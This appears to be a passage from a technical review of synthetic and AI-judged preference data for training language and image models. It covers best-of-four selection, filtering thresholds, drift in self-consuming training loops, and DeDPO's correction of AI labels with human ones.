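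Wijaya and colleagues also varied the number of pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the POPE score was 82.1, lower than the untrained model's. It reached 84.8 with 5,000 pairs and 87.5 with 7,000, then barely changed. Both Object HalBench figures also improved steadily as the set grew from 2,000 pairs. More Synth-Align pairs therefore helped, at least up to a point, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the scoring contributed. Wijaya and colleagues didn't test that directly by comparing Synth-Align pairs with pairs drawn at random from the same images and answers.

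### The best of four can still be bad

The highest-scoring of four images or answers isn't necessarily good. If Stable Diffusion can't draw what a prompt describes, the least bad of four failed images goes into the dataset. GPT-4 may then ask about something that isn't in the picture, since it wrote the question from the prompt. Similarly, if all four LLaVA models describe the same nonexistent object, one of those answers still becomes the chosen one. This is a real possibility because the models are closely related. If all four answers are good, one is still rejected.

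The rule also applies no matter how close the scores are. Two pictures of a train crossing a bridge scored 2.08 and 2.15, and that small difference determined which one was kept. A near tie does little harm with images, since either would serve, but with answers it may make the training signal close to arbitrary.

Wijaya and colleagues checked how often ImageReward picked the same image as two other models that score how well an image matches a text. It agreed with CLIP on the best of the four images 36.8% of the time and with BLIP 31.8% of the time. Random choices among four images would match 25% of the time, so these rates are not far above chance, though Wijaya and colleagues read them as a sign of aligned preferences. All three models agreed on 11.8% of prompts, against about 6% by chance. Agreement may be low partly because the four images are often about equally good. Wu and colleagues'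 human annotators also often disagreed when the images came from similar generators.

### A judge of answers that probably cannot see the image

In the formula for scoring answers, $R_{\text{resp}}(y_j)$ depends only on the answer, which taken literally would mean that ArmoRM receives neither the image nor the question. The notation is too loose to confirm this, because the formula for ImageReward also omits the prompt, even though Wijaya and colleagues describe that model as assessing how well the image matches the prompt.

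ArmoRM's design is better evidence. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced it, describes a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a text model. Its developers took an existing text reward model, trained a new final layer to score several qualities separately, and tested the result on RewardBench, a benchmark for language reward models. It scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the model it started from. Nothing in this design takes an image as input, so ArmoRM most likely receives no more than the question and the answer.

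Scoring answers without the image is a serious limitation for data meant to reduce hallucination. If one answer calls a bus red and another calls it blue, the judge can't determine which is right. Its "correctness" score can only reflect whether an answer is plausible and agrees with the question.

The benchmark results suggest that the scores were still useful, probably for two reasons. First, some hallucinations can be detected from the text alone. In one published pair, the rejected answer speculates about greenery and parks that train passengers might see, which a text-only judge can mark down as guesswork. Second, the judge may be detecting which model wrote each answer. If the strongest of the four LLaVA models writes better and also interprets images more accurately, favouring polished prose will tend to favour accurate descriptions. Neither explanation applies to wrong answers that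 are written fluently and confidently.

Another published pair shows that a verdict may have little to do with the image. The question is how the lines and glaze of a vase imitate ocean waves, and both answers accept the comparison. Wijaya and colleagues fault the rejected answer for repetition.

### Minimum scores and gaps in a pipeline for text

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), from a recent Japanese project, has rules for the cases that Synth-Align lets through. The paper describes two open language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. The researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers, then had it write four answers to each prompt. A larger open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, scored most of these answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and scored answers to safety-related prompts from 1 to 5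 for safety.

As in Synth-Align, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, but a pair also had to pass several checks:

- For helpfulness, the chosen answer had to score above 6 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points.
- For safety, it had to score above 3 and win by at least 1 point.
- Neither answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other, a limit that Liu and colleagues set to counter length bias.

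These rules left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Under 1% of the smaller model's pairs came from the safety prompts.

The score rules also change which prompts appear in the data. A prompt drops out if all four answers are poor, because none reaches the minimum score, or if all four are equally good, because there is no gap between their scores. The remaining prompts are those the model answers well only some of the time. The counts for a set of Japanese mathematics problems fit this pattern. The smaller model yielded 2,251 pairs when set to reason briefly and 478 when set to reason at length, perhaps because longer reasoning made its answers more uniform. The larger model yielded fewer pairs at both settings. Such a dataset concentrates on what the model can still learn, but it no longer reflects the mix of questions people ask.

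A minimum score means little if the judge's scale is unreliable. Liu and colleagues used only models whose licences let others use the resulting data freely, which ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models, Claude and Llama. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the example answers for the earlier fine-tuning stage, so it was scoring a model trained to imitate it, which may have made the scores too high. Their recipe is careful, but they report benchmark scores only for the earlier training stages and the finished models, not for the fine-tuned models just before DPO, so readers can't tell how much the filtering helped.

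### Building pairs for image generators from critiques and edits

Ranking several sampled images doesn't show which differences between them mattered, because two images from the same prompt may differ in dozens of ways. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead produce the second image by editing the first.

The pipeline starts with a generated image and its prompt. LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model specialised for evaluation, describes where the image departs from the prompt. A second vision-language model turns this critique into two or three instructions of at most eight words each, such as one to change a dog's colour. ControlNet, a tool that steers an image generator with an existing picture, then redraws the image while leaving most of it unchanged. ImageReward scores both versions, and the higher-scoring one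 becomes the chosen image.

The last step is necessary because only about 60% of the edited images scored higher than the originals. The rest still produced pairs, with the edited image as the rejected one. The two images in each pair share most of their content, so the training signal concentrates on the part that changed.

The source of the critique also mattered. GPT-4o proposed worse edits when Zhao and colleagues asked it to criticise the image first than when it proposed edits directly. It proposed the best edits when it worked from LLaVA-Critic's critique. Zhao and colleagues measured these differences partly with other reward models and did not use human raters.

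To test the pairs, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, and then added 100,000 edited pairs. They scored the results with four automatic measures, and higher is better on all of them. PickScore and HPSv2, which comes from Wu and colleagues' dataset, are reward models based on people's choices. The aesthetic score predicts visual appeal.

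| Preference training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.33 | 0.173 | 0.2622 | 5.95 |
| 100,000 human pairs | 20.66 | 0.278 | 0.2650 | 6.04 |
| the same pairs with ImageReward's verdicts | 20.45 | 0.391 | 0.2645 | 6.10 |
| 200,000 human pairs | 20.74 | 0.364 | 0.2657 | 6.09 |
| 100,000 human pairs, then 100,000 edited pairs | 20.75 | 0.440 | 0.2663 | 6.11 |

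Adding edited pairs worked at least as well as adding the same number of human pairs, but the clearest gain is on ImageReward, the model that labelled the edited pairs. This calls for caution because, in the third row, replacing human labels with ImageReward's on the same images raised the ImageReward score by 0.11 but lowered both PickScore and HPSv2. The edited pairs did not cause such losses for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the larger SDXL model, PickScore fell slightly, and Zhao and colleagues saw no significant general improvement in visual quality.

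Zhao and colleagues motivate their work by pointing out that reward models are opaque and can be exploited. The critique makes the edit easier to understand, but they still use a reward model to choose the preferred image.

### How good the judge has to be

None of these pipelines has a rule for how many errors a judge may make. Feng and colleagues derive one for a simple case with two overlapping classes of examples, each shaped like a bell curve in many dimensions. A generator labels each example and is wrong with probability $p$. A judge, without access to the true classes, keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a mislabelled one with probability $\psi$. A new classifier then trains only on the examples the judge kept.

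Of all the generated examples, a share $(1-p)\phi$ is correct and survives, and a share $p\psi$ is wrong and survives. The correct ones are in the majority if

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that $p_\star$ is a sharp threshold when data is unlimited. The new classifier matches the best possible one if the generator's error rate is below $p_\star$, and learns the classes the wrong way round if the error rate is above it.

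Without a filter, $\psi$ equals $\phi$ and the threshold is 0.5. A judge that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises the threshold to 0.75. With that judge, a generator that is wrong 70% of the time is good enough, because 56% of the surviving examples are correct. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, only 43% of the surviving examples are correct, which is not good enough. A perfect judge raises the threshold to 1.

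Only the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$ matters. A judge that keeps 9% of the correct examples and 3% of the wrong ones has the same threshold of 0.75 but discards more data. This is the strongest theoretical support for strict filtering, because a developer can discard most of the generated data and easily produce more. But strictness helps only if it removes wrong examples at a higher rate than correct ones.

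With limited data the threshold is less sharp, and more data isn't always better. In simulations with a judge that was wrong in about one case in twelve, training on around 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then returned to eigenvalues and trained new models from scratch on the first model's answers. Training on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, still produced a worse model than the first. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried judges that kept every correct answer but let some wrong ones through at random. The new model began to beat the first at a threshold of about 0.65, where the judge let through 54% of the wrong answers.

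Even a filter that passed many wrong answers was therefore enough. Feng and colleagues say this agrees with the theory because 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. At that rate, only about a third of the answers passing the filter would be correct, and the theorem would predict failure. Training probably succeeded anyway because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two classes every error supports the same wrong answer. If so, the theorem is too strict for tasks with many possible answers, as long as the errors are scattered. A systematic error, such as habitually describing objects that usually appear together, would behave more like the two-class case.

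In their other experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of selecting generated summaries to train a new copy of Llama 2, and scored each new model by how many words its summaries shared with the human ones.

A model trained on randomly selected generated summaries was worse than the generator when the amount of data was equal, and nearly as good with more data. Selecting the summaries closest to the human ones worked best, and training on the top eighth produced a better model than training on every human summary. However, this selection required a human summary of every article and used the same word-overlap measure that scored the final models.

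Llama 3, one of the more realistic judges, wrote better summaries than the generator after fine-tuning. Surprisingly, though, selecting the generator's summaries that Llama 3 found most predictable worked about as well as selecting at random. Llama 2, the generator, did better when it selected from its own summaries in the same way, and the model trained on its selections outperformed it. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama 3's estimates were less closely related to text from another model. They also note that most of the articles were new to the generator, which gave self-selection fresh input to work with. For pipeline designers, this means a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its value as a judge.

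In both experiments, $p_\star$ tracked the final models' performance, and Feng and colleagues recommend measuring it before training. This requires knowing which outputs are correct, or how close they are to a reference answer, for at least a sample of the data. A computer can check this for eigenvalues, but somebody has to provide trusted labels for open-ended answers.

### From correct answers to preference pairs

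Feng and colleagues trained models to imitate the selected outputs, whereas DPO learns from comparisons. Their two-class theorem still fits verdicts, because a verdict also has two possible values (either the first output is better or the second is). A rule that keeps only pairs with a wide score margin serves as the filter, and it raises the theorem's threshold if wrong verdicts usually have narrow margins.

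A biased judge may do the opposite. If it strongly favours long answers, its widest margins may occur where a long, poor answer beats a short, good one. Suppose the margin rule keeps 60% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the right ones. The threshold then falls to $1/(1+0.6/0.4) = 0.4$, lower than with no filter. Liu and colleagues' limit on length differences guards against this bias, but each additional bias would need its own check.

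The theorem also assumes that the judge decides on each example independently. Choosing the best of four breaks this assumption, because whether an answer is kept depends on the other three. More importantly, the examples come from the true distribution, and only their labels are synthetic. The articles in the summary experiment were real, and the random matrices came from the same source as the test matrices. In Synth-Align, the images and questions are generated too, and scoring images one at a time can't reveal that a whole kind of image is missing. Feng and colleagues also measure success by whether answers are correct or close to a reference, so a model could pass their test while giving every user nearly the same answer.

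## The case that selection itself causes drift

Feng and colleagues showed that a judge can raise the share of correct examples in generated data. The same judge also changes how often each kind of output appears, even when the kinds differ in ways unrelated to correctness. If it slightly favours one style, the next model produces more of that style, and the same judge then selects from that model's outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-run outcome of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

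Their main proofs assume unlimited samples and a model that fits its training data exactly. These assumptions remove the three errors that caused the collapse Shumailov and colleagues described, so any remaining drift comes from selection alone.

### One winner out of K candidates

The idea came from how people commonly use Midjourney, a commercial image generator. It offers four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, is made up of these enlarged images, so Midjourney users were selecting training data, whether or not they meant to.

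In the mathematical version, the model of round $t$, written $p_t$, generates $K$ outputs independently. A judge with reward $r$ picks one of them, with probabilities proportional to their selection weights $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$. This is the Bradley–Terry rule extended from two outputs to $K$. The next model learns to imitate the winners and never sees the losers. Ferbach and colleagues show that each round multiplies the probability of every output by a selection factor $H$:

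$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H^K_{p_t}(x),\qquad H^K_{p_t}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x)+w(y_1)+\dots+w(y_{K-1})}\right]$$

The rivals $y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}$ are random outputs of the current model, and the fraction is $K$ times the chance that $x$ beats them. An output that wins one contest in $K$ has a factor of 1 and stays as common as before. The factor can't exceed $K$, even for an output that always wins, so a small $K$ limits how much one round can change the distribution.

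As $K$ grows, the rivals' average weight becomes predictable and the factor approaches a simpler form:

$$H^\infty_{p_t}(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y)}\big]}$$

The numerator is the output's selection weight, and the denominator is the average weight under the current model. Outputs with above-average weights become more common, and those with below-average weights become rarer. The average rises each round, so an output of middling weight can become more common at first and then rarer.

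### From a fifth of the outputs to nearly all of them

Suppose that 20% of an image generator's portraits have golden lighting, and that this style has twice the selection weight of every other. In a comparison of two images, the golden one would win two times out of three. With very many candidates, its share after one round is

$$\frac{0.2\times 2}{0.2\times 2+0.8\times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Every further round doubles the odds again. They start at 1 to 4 and reach 256 to 1 after ten rounds.

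| Rounds | Very many candidates | Two candidates | Very many candidates, half of the data from the original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 55.1% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 88.2% | 37.0% |

With only two candidates, the change is slower, partly because both are sometimes golden portraits and one must be rejected, but the loop still reaches the same end state.

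The shares of the other styles all shrink by the same factor. A style that made up 1% of the portraits falls to about one in 20,000 after ten rounds with many candidates, even though the judge never marked it as bad and only found it less attractive than golden lighting.

Synth-Align and the Japanese LLM-jp-4 pipeline always take the highest-scoring of four answers instead of drawing a winner at random. If a judge always scored golden portraits highest, a golden one would win whenever at least one of the four candidates was golden. The share of golden portraits would rise from 20% to $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, in one round and to 97% in two. The same formula showed why sampling four answers helps a generator that is right only a fifth of the time, and it gives the same result whether the judge selects for quality or lighting.

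### Equivalent to reward training with a weakening penalty

With many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection multiply each output's original probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, apart from a normalising constant. The optimal solution of reward training with penalty weight $\beta$, from which DPO also starts, multiplies it by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The two are identical if $\beta = 1/t$, so repeated selection acts like reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every round, although nobody computes a reward gradient or a penalty.

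The equivalence also means that a single DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, could have the same effect as ten rounds of selection. If golden portraits won two-thirds of the comparisons in a preference dataset, the ideal DPO solution at this setting would use golden lighting 99.6% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of that solution, but it moves toward it from the first step.

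Updating the reference model after each round adds to the drift. If every round reached its optimal solution with the same reward, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, each using the previous round's model as its reference, would produce the same model as one run at $\beta \approx 0.033$. Keeping the original model as the reference prevents this, because every round then has the same optimal solution.

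Ferbach and colleagues also bound the speed of the process for any $K$. If $r_*$ is the highest reward that the original model can reach, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r(x)}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r(x)}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r(x)}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Each round, the average weight rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the weights. For the golden portraits, the average weight starts at 1.2 and the variance at 0.16. With many candidates, the average after one round must be at least 1.28, and it is actually 1.33. The average can't exceed the maximum weight, so the gains must eventually shrink to zero, which requires the variance to fall to zero. Selection therefore improves reward by removing differences between outputs.

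The final distribution is the original one restricted to outputs with the highest reward, provided the original model produces them with positive probability. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original relative proportions. A judge that only checks whether an answer is correct creates many ties, so different correct answers can survive, while a reward model with finely graded scores creates almost none. In one toy experiment, Ferbach and colleagues gave every point near the target the same reward to keep the outputs from shrinking to a single point.

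### A neutral-looking judge on CIFAR-10

They also tested the loop on real images, training a generator related to diffusion models on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10's training set, which cover ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, used the judge's comparisons to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. The judge was an image classifier with 92.4% accuracy on test photographs.

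In the first experiment, the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the generator's output had collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary quality control. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class, a seemingly neutral test of whether an image is recognisable. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew increasingly unequal over the rounds. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

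Precision rose in both experiments, so the images had not generally become less realistic. The Fréchet Inception Distance worsened sharply, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal classes. In Hataya and colleagues' experiments, the same score improved while the range of images shrank, so it is an unreliable way to detect this kind of drift.

A third experiment used the confidence reward again, but two-thirds of each round's training data were real photographs. The class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average confidence rose and then levelled off.

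### How much original data it takes

The last column of the table shows the same effect for the portraits. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, the golden share $s$ settles where

$$s = \tfrac12\times 0.2 + \tfrac12\times\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

which gives about 37%. The judge still moves the model, but the original data pulls it back with equal force once the share has risen that far.

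Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the drift when selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per contest. With two candidates and a third of the data selected, no output can become more than twice as likely as it was originally. The condition gets harder to meet as $K$ grows. If a judge picks one image out of four, more than three-quarters of the data must be original. The half-original example doesn't meet the condition, so this theorem doesn't explain why it settles.

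Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that, under some further conditions, a training loop with unlimited candidates and any fixed share of original data converges to a stable mixture.

Their other result is that, without original data, a slight change in the reward can completely change the final distribution. Suppose golden lighting should not affect the judge's choices, but the judge mistakenly gives it 1% more weight. After ten rounds with many candidates, its share rises from 20% to 21.6%, which a developer could easily miss. After 500 rounds, it reaches 97%. If half of the data comes from the original distribution, the share never exceeds 20.2%. Nobody runs 500 rounds of preference training, so in practice moderate biases, such as the factor of two, are more dangerous than tiny ones.

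### A judge that accepts or rejects

Many filters don't compare outputs with one another. They accept or reject each one separately, and Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when such a judge is partly wrong. Their theory uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ as $x^\top\theta$ plus random noise. The true coefficients are $\theta^\star$. The judge has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example if

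$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how far an example may be from the judge's estimate (it is no longer a reward), and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model retrains on the accepted examples without access to $\theta_c$. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the judge's bias.

Yi and colleagues first work out the case where the mechanism is easiest to follow, estimating a single average. Suppose values scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1 and the developer has 100 real observations, so the expected squared error of their mean is 0.01. The developer generates a very large number of values around this estimate. The judge accepts those within 1 of its own centre, and the mean of the accepted values becomes the new estimate. Each round removes about 71% of the distance between the estimate and the judge's centre. The table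 gives the expected squared error calculated from their formulas.

| Judge's centre off by | Real data only | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0059 | 0.0084 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0209 | 0.0336 | 0.0400 |

Filtering trades variance for bias. The judge pulls estimates from different real samples towards the same point, which cuts the random error, but that point may be wrong. In the third row, the judge's bias is as large as the typical error of the real data. One round still cuts the squared error by about 40%, because the random error shrinks faster than the bias builds up. Later rounds erase the whole gain, so testing only the first round would mislead a developer into continuing.

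Yi and colleagues prove that, in the regression model, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. If the judge in the table accepted values within 2 of its centre instead of 1, each round would remove only about 23% of the remaining distance. Strict filtering therefore speeds up improvement when the judge is good, but it also speeds up the damage when the judge is biased.

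If a filter limits values on only one side, the estimate never settles. When the judge rejects values above a ceiling but accepts everything below it, the estimate eventually falls below any given level. In this model, a rule that removes only short answers would have the opposite effect, and the average length would keep growing. Liu and colleagues' length limit works in both directions, which avoids this particular problem.

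### Handwritten digits and news summaries

To test the theory on images, Yi and colleagues trained a small generator on only 500 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a second network, the judge, to tell real digits from generated ones, using all 60,000 MNIST training pictures and an equal number of generated ones. In each round they generated new digits, kept the 10% that the judge rated most realistic, and retrained the generator on those.

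The judge made this selection separately for each digit from 0 to 9. Otherwise, the digits that are easiest to draw would have dominated the training set, much as some classes did on CIFAR-10. Such quotas work only for categories the developer knows about in advance.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) improved quickly for about 15 rounds and then levelled off. After 40 rounds the best version scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all the real pictures. Without a judge, the generator deteriorated badly.

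A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, is low when a model accounts well for real test pictures. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even though the digits were still becoming sharper. It ended at about 111, against 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real pictures. Yi and colleagues explain that their judge favors realistic-looking digits and tends to reject unusual ones that the generator draws less convincingly, so the easier ones become too common.

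The judge had seen 120 times as many real pictures as the generator, and the gains depended on that advantage. With judges trained on fewer pictures, the gains levelled off earlier and the generator sometimes ended up worse. When the researchers instead started with a generator trained on all 60,000 pictures, filtering prevented the deterioration but did not improve the Fréchet distance.

They also ran the loop on text, using the language model SmolLM2-135M (135 million parameters) and XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Over 15 rounds, the judge kept the top 12.5% of the generated summaries. It could compare them with the human-written ones, so the test is weak evidence about judges that lack a reference answer. The scores appear only as curves.

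### How closely the proofs match preference training

These results describe simpler procedures than developers use. Ferbach and colleagues treat the model as one distribution over outputs, with no prompts, and assume the judge's reward stays the same in every round. Two later papers relax parts of this setup. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that train on one another's selected outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change in response to what the models produce.

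The simple formula for the selection factor also assumes unlimited candidates, while real pipelines often generate two or four. Smaller pools slow the drift, as the table of portraits shows, but always picking the best candidate speeds it up again.

A larger difference is that the models in these proofs, like those of Feng and colleagues, imitate the winners instead of learning from comparisons. Zhao, Fu and Pham note that their loop with two candidates uses the same Bradley–Terry rule as DPO, but they call it "DPO-like" and don't claim the procedures are the same. The link through the ideal solution is firmer, because that solution depends only on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, but it doesn't cover likelihood displacement.

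The theory of Yi and colleagues is limited as an account of drift because their generator adds the same amount of random noise in every round, so its outputs can't become less varied, however strict the judge is. The proof shows where the centre of the distribution goes, but evidence of lost variety has to come from the digit experiment or the results of Ferbach and colleagues.

### When moving towards the judge is the goal

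A supporter of filtering can accept all of these proofs and still deny that they describe a fault, because preference training is meant to change what a model produces. If a chatbot invents facts in 20% of its answers, nobody wants to preserve the original distribution, and a loop that reduces that share to zero has worked. Ferbach and colleagues themselves describe selection as an implicit form of preference optimisation, and "provably" in their title refers to this success as much as to the loss of variety.

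The reply is convincing where one kind of output is better for everyone and the judge can recognise it, as with correct eigenvalues or accurate descriptions of a photograph. Variety among wrong answers has no value, and selection preserves variety among correct answers if the judge gives them all the same score.

It is much weaker for matters of taste. In the portrait example, a third of the verdicts went against golden lighting. A model that followed the verdicts in proportion would use the style about two-thirds of the time, but repeated selection pushes the model towards using it every time. Even if the preference is genuine, the result can serve people badly, because a user who wants different lighting will rarely get it without asking. Anyone who later trains on these portraits will also find few examples of other lighting.

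The reply also holds only if the judge represents the people the model will serve. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings of generated images. A reward model trained on those ratings helped select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset for training image generators. The ratings' documentation warns that the raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

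Having many raters does not by itself protect minority tastes. Zhao, Fu and Pham allow raters to differ and be inconsistent, but treat their differences as independent noise on each candidate. Without original data, their loop still ends with the outputs with the highest average weight.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a more hopeful result by letting one group's taste decide each contest as a whole. A first reward $r_1$ governs a share $q$ of the contests and a second reward $r_2$ governs the rest. With many candidates, the update becomes

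$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

As one group's favourite becomes rare, the contests governed by that group's reward boost it more strongly, because the average in the denominator falls. Falahati and colleagues prove that this preserves both favourites, even without any original data, if the two rewards favour clearly different outputs and neither group governs too small a share of the contests. Outputs that neither group favours still disappear.

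The protection is partial when preferences are mild. Suppose one group decides 60% of the contests and gives golden lighting ten times the weight of plain lighting, while the other group does the reverse. By this formula, golden portraits settle at 62%, close to the first group's share. If each group favours its style by only two to one, they settle at 80%. At that ratio, the preferred style of a group that decides fewer than a third of the contests disappears.

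## The case for keeping human labels and real data in the mix

When a training loop selects its own outputs, the model drifts towards whatever its judge prefers. Advocates of keeping human labels and real data in training argue that something from outside the loop has to limit this drift. Human labels on a sample of pairs show how far an AI judge's verdicts differ from people's. Real photographs and texts give the model examples that no generator made, and can pull its distribution back towards the original one.

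### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Imagine an AI judge that compares a large set of pairs, each with one image in style A and one in style B, and prefers A in 70% of them. People then label a random subset of the pairs. On this subset, the judge prefers A in 72% of pairs and people prefer it in 60%, so the judge overstates people's preference for A by 12 points. Subtracting 12 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

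The people's own figure of 60% is also a fair estimate, but it depends on which pairs landed in the subset. The judge chose A in 72% of the subset and 70% of the whole set, which suggests that the subset happened to favour A by about 2 points. The corrected estimate adjusts for this too. It can use the judge's choices even though the judge is biased, because the bias affects both percentages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

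The precision of the correction depends on how many pairs people label, not on their share of the dataset. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the estimate of the 12-point bias has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 human labels and about 1.2 points with 1,250.

Pham and colleagues apply this correction to a loss instead of a percentage. Their method, DeDPO (debiased DPO), treats preference training as classification. For pair $i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that the second image wins according to the model in training, which is the value of $\sigma$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss. The human label $z_i$ is 1 if a person preferred the second image and 0 otherwise, and $\hat z_i$ is the AI judge's label for the same pair. The loss on one pair is $\ell(q,z) = -z\log q-(1-z)\log(1-q)$. With $N$ pairs in total, of which people labelled $n$, DeDPO minimises

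$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeDPO}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(q_i,\hat z_i)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(q_i,z_i)-\ell(q_i,\hat z_i)\big]$$

The first term corresponds to the 70% in the example and the second to the correction of −12 points. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the expected value of this loss equals that of DPO with human labels on every pair, however bad the judge is. The technique comes from causal inference, where statisticians use similar estimators to handle missing data, which here are the human labels nobody collected.

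The same loss can be written with one target per pair. An unchecked pair keeps the AI label as its target, and a human-labelled pair gets

$$\hat z_i+\frac{N}{n}\,(z_i-\hat z_i)$$

If people label a quarter of the pairs, $N/n$ is 4. Where the judge and the person agree, the target stays at 0 or 1. Where the judge says 0 and the person says 1, the target becomes 4, and in the opposite case it becomes −3. At the start of training, when the model gives both images even odds, a disputed pair has seven times as much influence on the model's update as an ordinary one. The extra influence makes up for similar errors among the unchecked pairs, but it also magnifies any mistake by the human labeller. The loss on a disputed pair also has no minimum, so a flexible model could keep lowering it indefinitely. The proofs avoid this by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded, and the experiments used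 short training runs.

### What the correction achieved

Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on FiFA-5K, a set of 5,000 pairs that other researchers had filtered from larger collections of human choices between generated images. They kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, label the other 3,750. They repeated the test with 5,000 pairs from HPDv2, Wu and colleagues' dataset. The table gives PickScores, and higher scores are better.

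| Labels used in training | SD 1.5, FiFA-5K | SDXL, FiFA-5K | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA-5K, adding uncorrected AI labels to 1,250 human labels made Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly worse than training it on the human labels alone. With DeDPO's correction, the same mix did about as well as 5,000 human labels. On HPDv2, there was little to correct. Mixing in the AI labels without correction scored slightly higher than DeDPO with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and quadrupling the human labels made no difference.

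The clearest evidence for DeDPO comes from tests that add more AI labels. With about 1,200 human labels, uncorrected training peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. Developers who use the correction can apparently add cheap AI labels without knowing when to stop.

Pham and colleagues used models instead of people to rate the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. It chose DeDPO's images over those of the model trained on 5,000 human labels in about 57% of comparisons for general preference and visual appeal, and chose the other model's in 27% to 31%. PickScore gave the two models practically equal scores, so at least one of the two measures is an unreliable guide to what people would prefer.

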